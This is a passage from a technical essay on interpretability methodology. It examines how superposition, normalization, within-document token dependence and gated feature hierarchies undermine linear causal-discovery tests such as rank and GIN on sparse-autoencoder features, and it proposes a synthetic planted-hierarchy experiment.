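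### Other departures from the linear model

Even if features did not gate one another, reading them from a language model could violate the assumptions in several ways.

When there are more features than dimensions, the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal, so one feature can interfere with two readings. For example, if a fourth feature's direction has a cosine of 0.15 with the directions of S1 and S3, both readings contain 0.15 times that feature. If all the features have equal variance and are otherwise uncorrelated, the difference between the readings of S1 and S2 has a correlation of about 0.016 with the reading of S3. About 36,000 tokens are enough to detect this at three standard errors. The interference also changes covariances, so rank tests can fail too.

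**Normalization.** Muchane and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, as Liu and Han did, which can create a large dependence between features. Suppose a vector has length 3 without S3, and S3 adds a component at a right angle to the rest that raises the length to 4. Scaling then makes every other feature a quarter smaller when S3 is active, so the variance of S1 − S2 falls by 44%, even if the original features were independent. A researcher can leave the residual stream unscaled, but the attention and feedforward layers read a normalized copy of it, so what they add to the stream still depends on the stream's length.

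Independence tests usually assume that samples are independent of each other, but tokens from the same document are not. Liu and Han drew their million tokens from 10,000 documents, about 100 from each. A feature such as French stays nearly constant within a document, so the million tokens provide only about 10,000 independent observations of it. A test that ignores this will reject independence too often. Taking one token from each document fixes the sampling problem, but two features can still be dependent when the same earlier word influences both.

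**Computed residuals.** *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) describes how a transformer updates the residual stream at each token. Each layer adds the output of its attention step, which draws on other tokens, and then the output of its feedforward step. This computation is deterministic once the text is fixed, so the residual of S1 given P is a function of the text and looks like noise only because the text varies. That alone does not invalidate the model, since the noise in a test score also has causes. But independence requires the parts of the text that determine one residual to be unrelated to those that determine the others, and all these residuals come from the same text through the same weights.

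### Models that allow for the gate

One reply is to let the parent change the variance of its children's noise. This is simple if the researcher can observe P, because the specific features in the example are fully independent among tokens with P active. If P is latent, a fourth specific feature, S4, can take its place. S4 is active only when P is, so S1, S2 and S3 should be independent among tokens with S4 active. In a linear model with independent noise, they would usually still be correlated, because a high value of S4 does not determine its parent's value. This check does not work if only one specific feature can be active at a time, as in the SAE by Muchane and colleagues.

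*Learning by Analogy* (2025) proves that a nonlinear hierarchy is identifiable if, among other conditions, the variables within each level are independent given the level above. The gated example satisfies this condition, but the proof also relies on derivatives of probability densities, and a feature that is exactly 0 on most tokens has no smooth density.

If each specific feature has its own linear measures, GIN can still find the lowest clusters despite the gate, as it can with other non-linear relations between latent variables. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* shows that tensor constraints, which extend rank constraints to higher-order cumulants, also require linear relations only between latent variables and their measures.

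Measures with independent noise are hard to find. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups similar SAE directions and finds that the typical group has 2.18 directions per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B. Several latents may therefore describe the same underlying structure. But because their directions are similar, they pick up much of the same interference, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

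Using rank tests alone is simpler. With a gate of this kind, each child's average is proportional to its parent, and the children are independent given the parent. The covariances are then the same as in a linear hierarchy, so the rank algorithm described earlier could recover a gated tree that meets the algorithm's other conditions, though it would leave some directions undetermined. If the parent is among the observed features, activation coverage could determine some of these directions, but with the false positives that Cao and colleagues found.

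Rank tests can also indicate a common parent where none exists. If two features are never active on the same token, their covariance is −pipj, where pi and pj are the shares of tokens on which they are active. Any four such features satisfy every tetrad constraint, even if they have no common parent. We can detect the error by checking the sign of the product of covariances c12c13c23, which is negative for these features but would be positive if they had a single linear cause.

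For features that are either on or off, a researcher can use probabilities instead of covariances. The joint probabilities form a table with the four possible states of (S1, S2) as rows and those of (S3, S4) as columns. This table could have rank 4, but in the gated example its rank is 2, the number of states of P. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses a related constraint, which also requires the hidden components to be non-negative, to prove that certain hierarchies of discrete latent variables are identifiable. This approach fits the gated example better than GIN does because it does not assume additive noise, but it requires clean on-or-off values, which noisy readings do not provide.

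### An experiment with a planted hierarchy

A failure of GIN on a language model could have several causes. A network trained on data with a known hierarchy could help distinguish them.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a useful starting point. Its program generates artificial activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. The standard settings also prevent siblings from being active together and scale each child's strength to its parent's, but researchers can change any part of the program. Training an SAE on this data takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 chip, so it is practical to try many variations.

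The first comparison would use two versions of the same hierarchy. The gated version would follow the example above, with four or more specific features for each general one. The additive version would keep the equation Si = P/2 + ni but draw each ni independently, from the same distribution as in the gated version: 0 with probability 0.9, and 1/2 or −1/2 with probability 0.05 each. The two versions would then have the same covariances and noise kurtosis, so any difference in the GIN results would have to come from the dependence between the noise terms and P.

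The next step would add the other departures to the additive version, one at a time:

| Version | Rank constraint | GIN | What would identify the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | holds | holds | |
| Gated | holds | fails | S1, S2 and S3 are independent when S4 is active |
| More features than dimensions | can fail | can fail | both hold again as dimensions increase |
| Vectors scaled to length 1 | can fail | fails | both hold again at the original lengths |
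| Many tokens per document | rejected too often | rejected too often | one token per document restores the correct error rate |

SynthSAEBench adds feature vectors together without running a network, so it cannot show how a network's computation affects the noise. To test this, researchers could train a small transformer on artificial text in which certain words appear only when a planted feature is active. They could then estimate each feature from the residual stream with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a known quantity. The error is the estimate minus the planted value. If GIN holds for the planted values but fails for the estimates, and the errors for S1 and S3 depend on each other, then the network or the probe created the dependence.

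The researchers should replace the probes with SAE latents only after this, to see how much merging and absorption change the results. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) suggests a check for this stage. When two planted features occur together, the active latents should be those that are active for either feature alone. Sufficiently wide SAEs behaved this way in the paper's synthetic test with 70 features.

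Each run would also need a test that should fail, such as a test of the wrong direction between two features in the additive version. If that test passes too, the sample is too small or the readings are too noisy, and a pass for the correct hierarchy is weak evidence. The researchers should therefore vary the share of each reading's variance that comes from its feature, from nearly all of it down to 1%. At 1%, the gated example would need about 180 million tokens.

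The S4 check could then be run on a real language model, using a family of features that can be active together. If the rank constraint held, GIN failed, and the remaining features became independent whenever one feature was active, a gate would be the most likely explanation.
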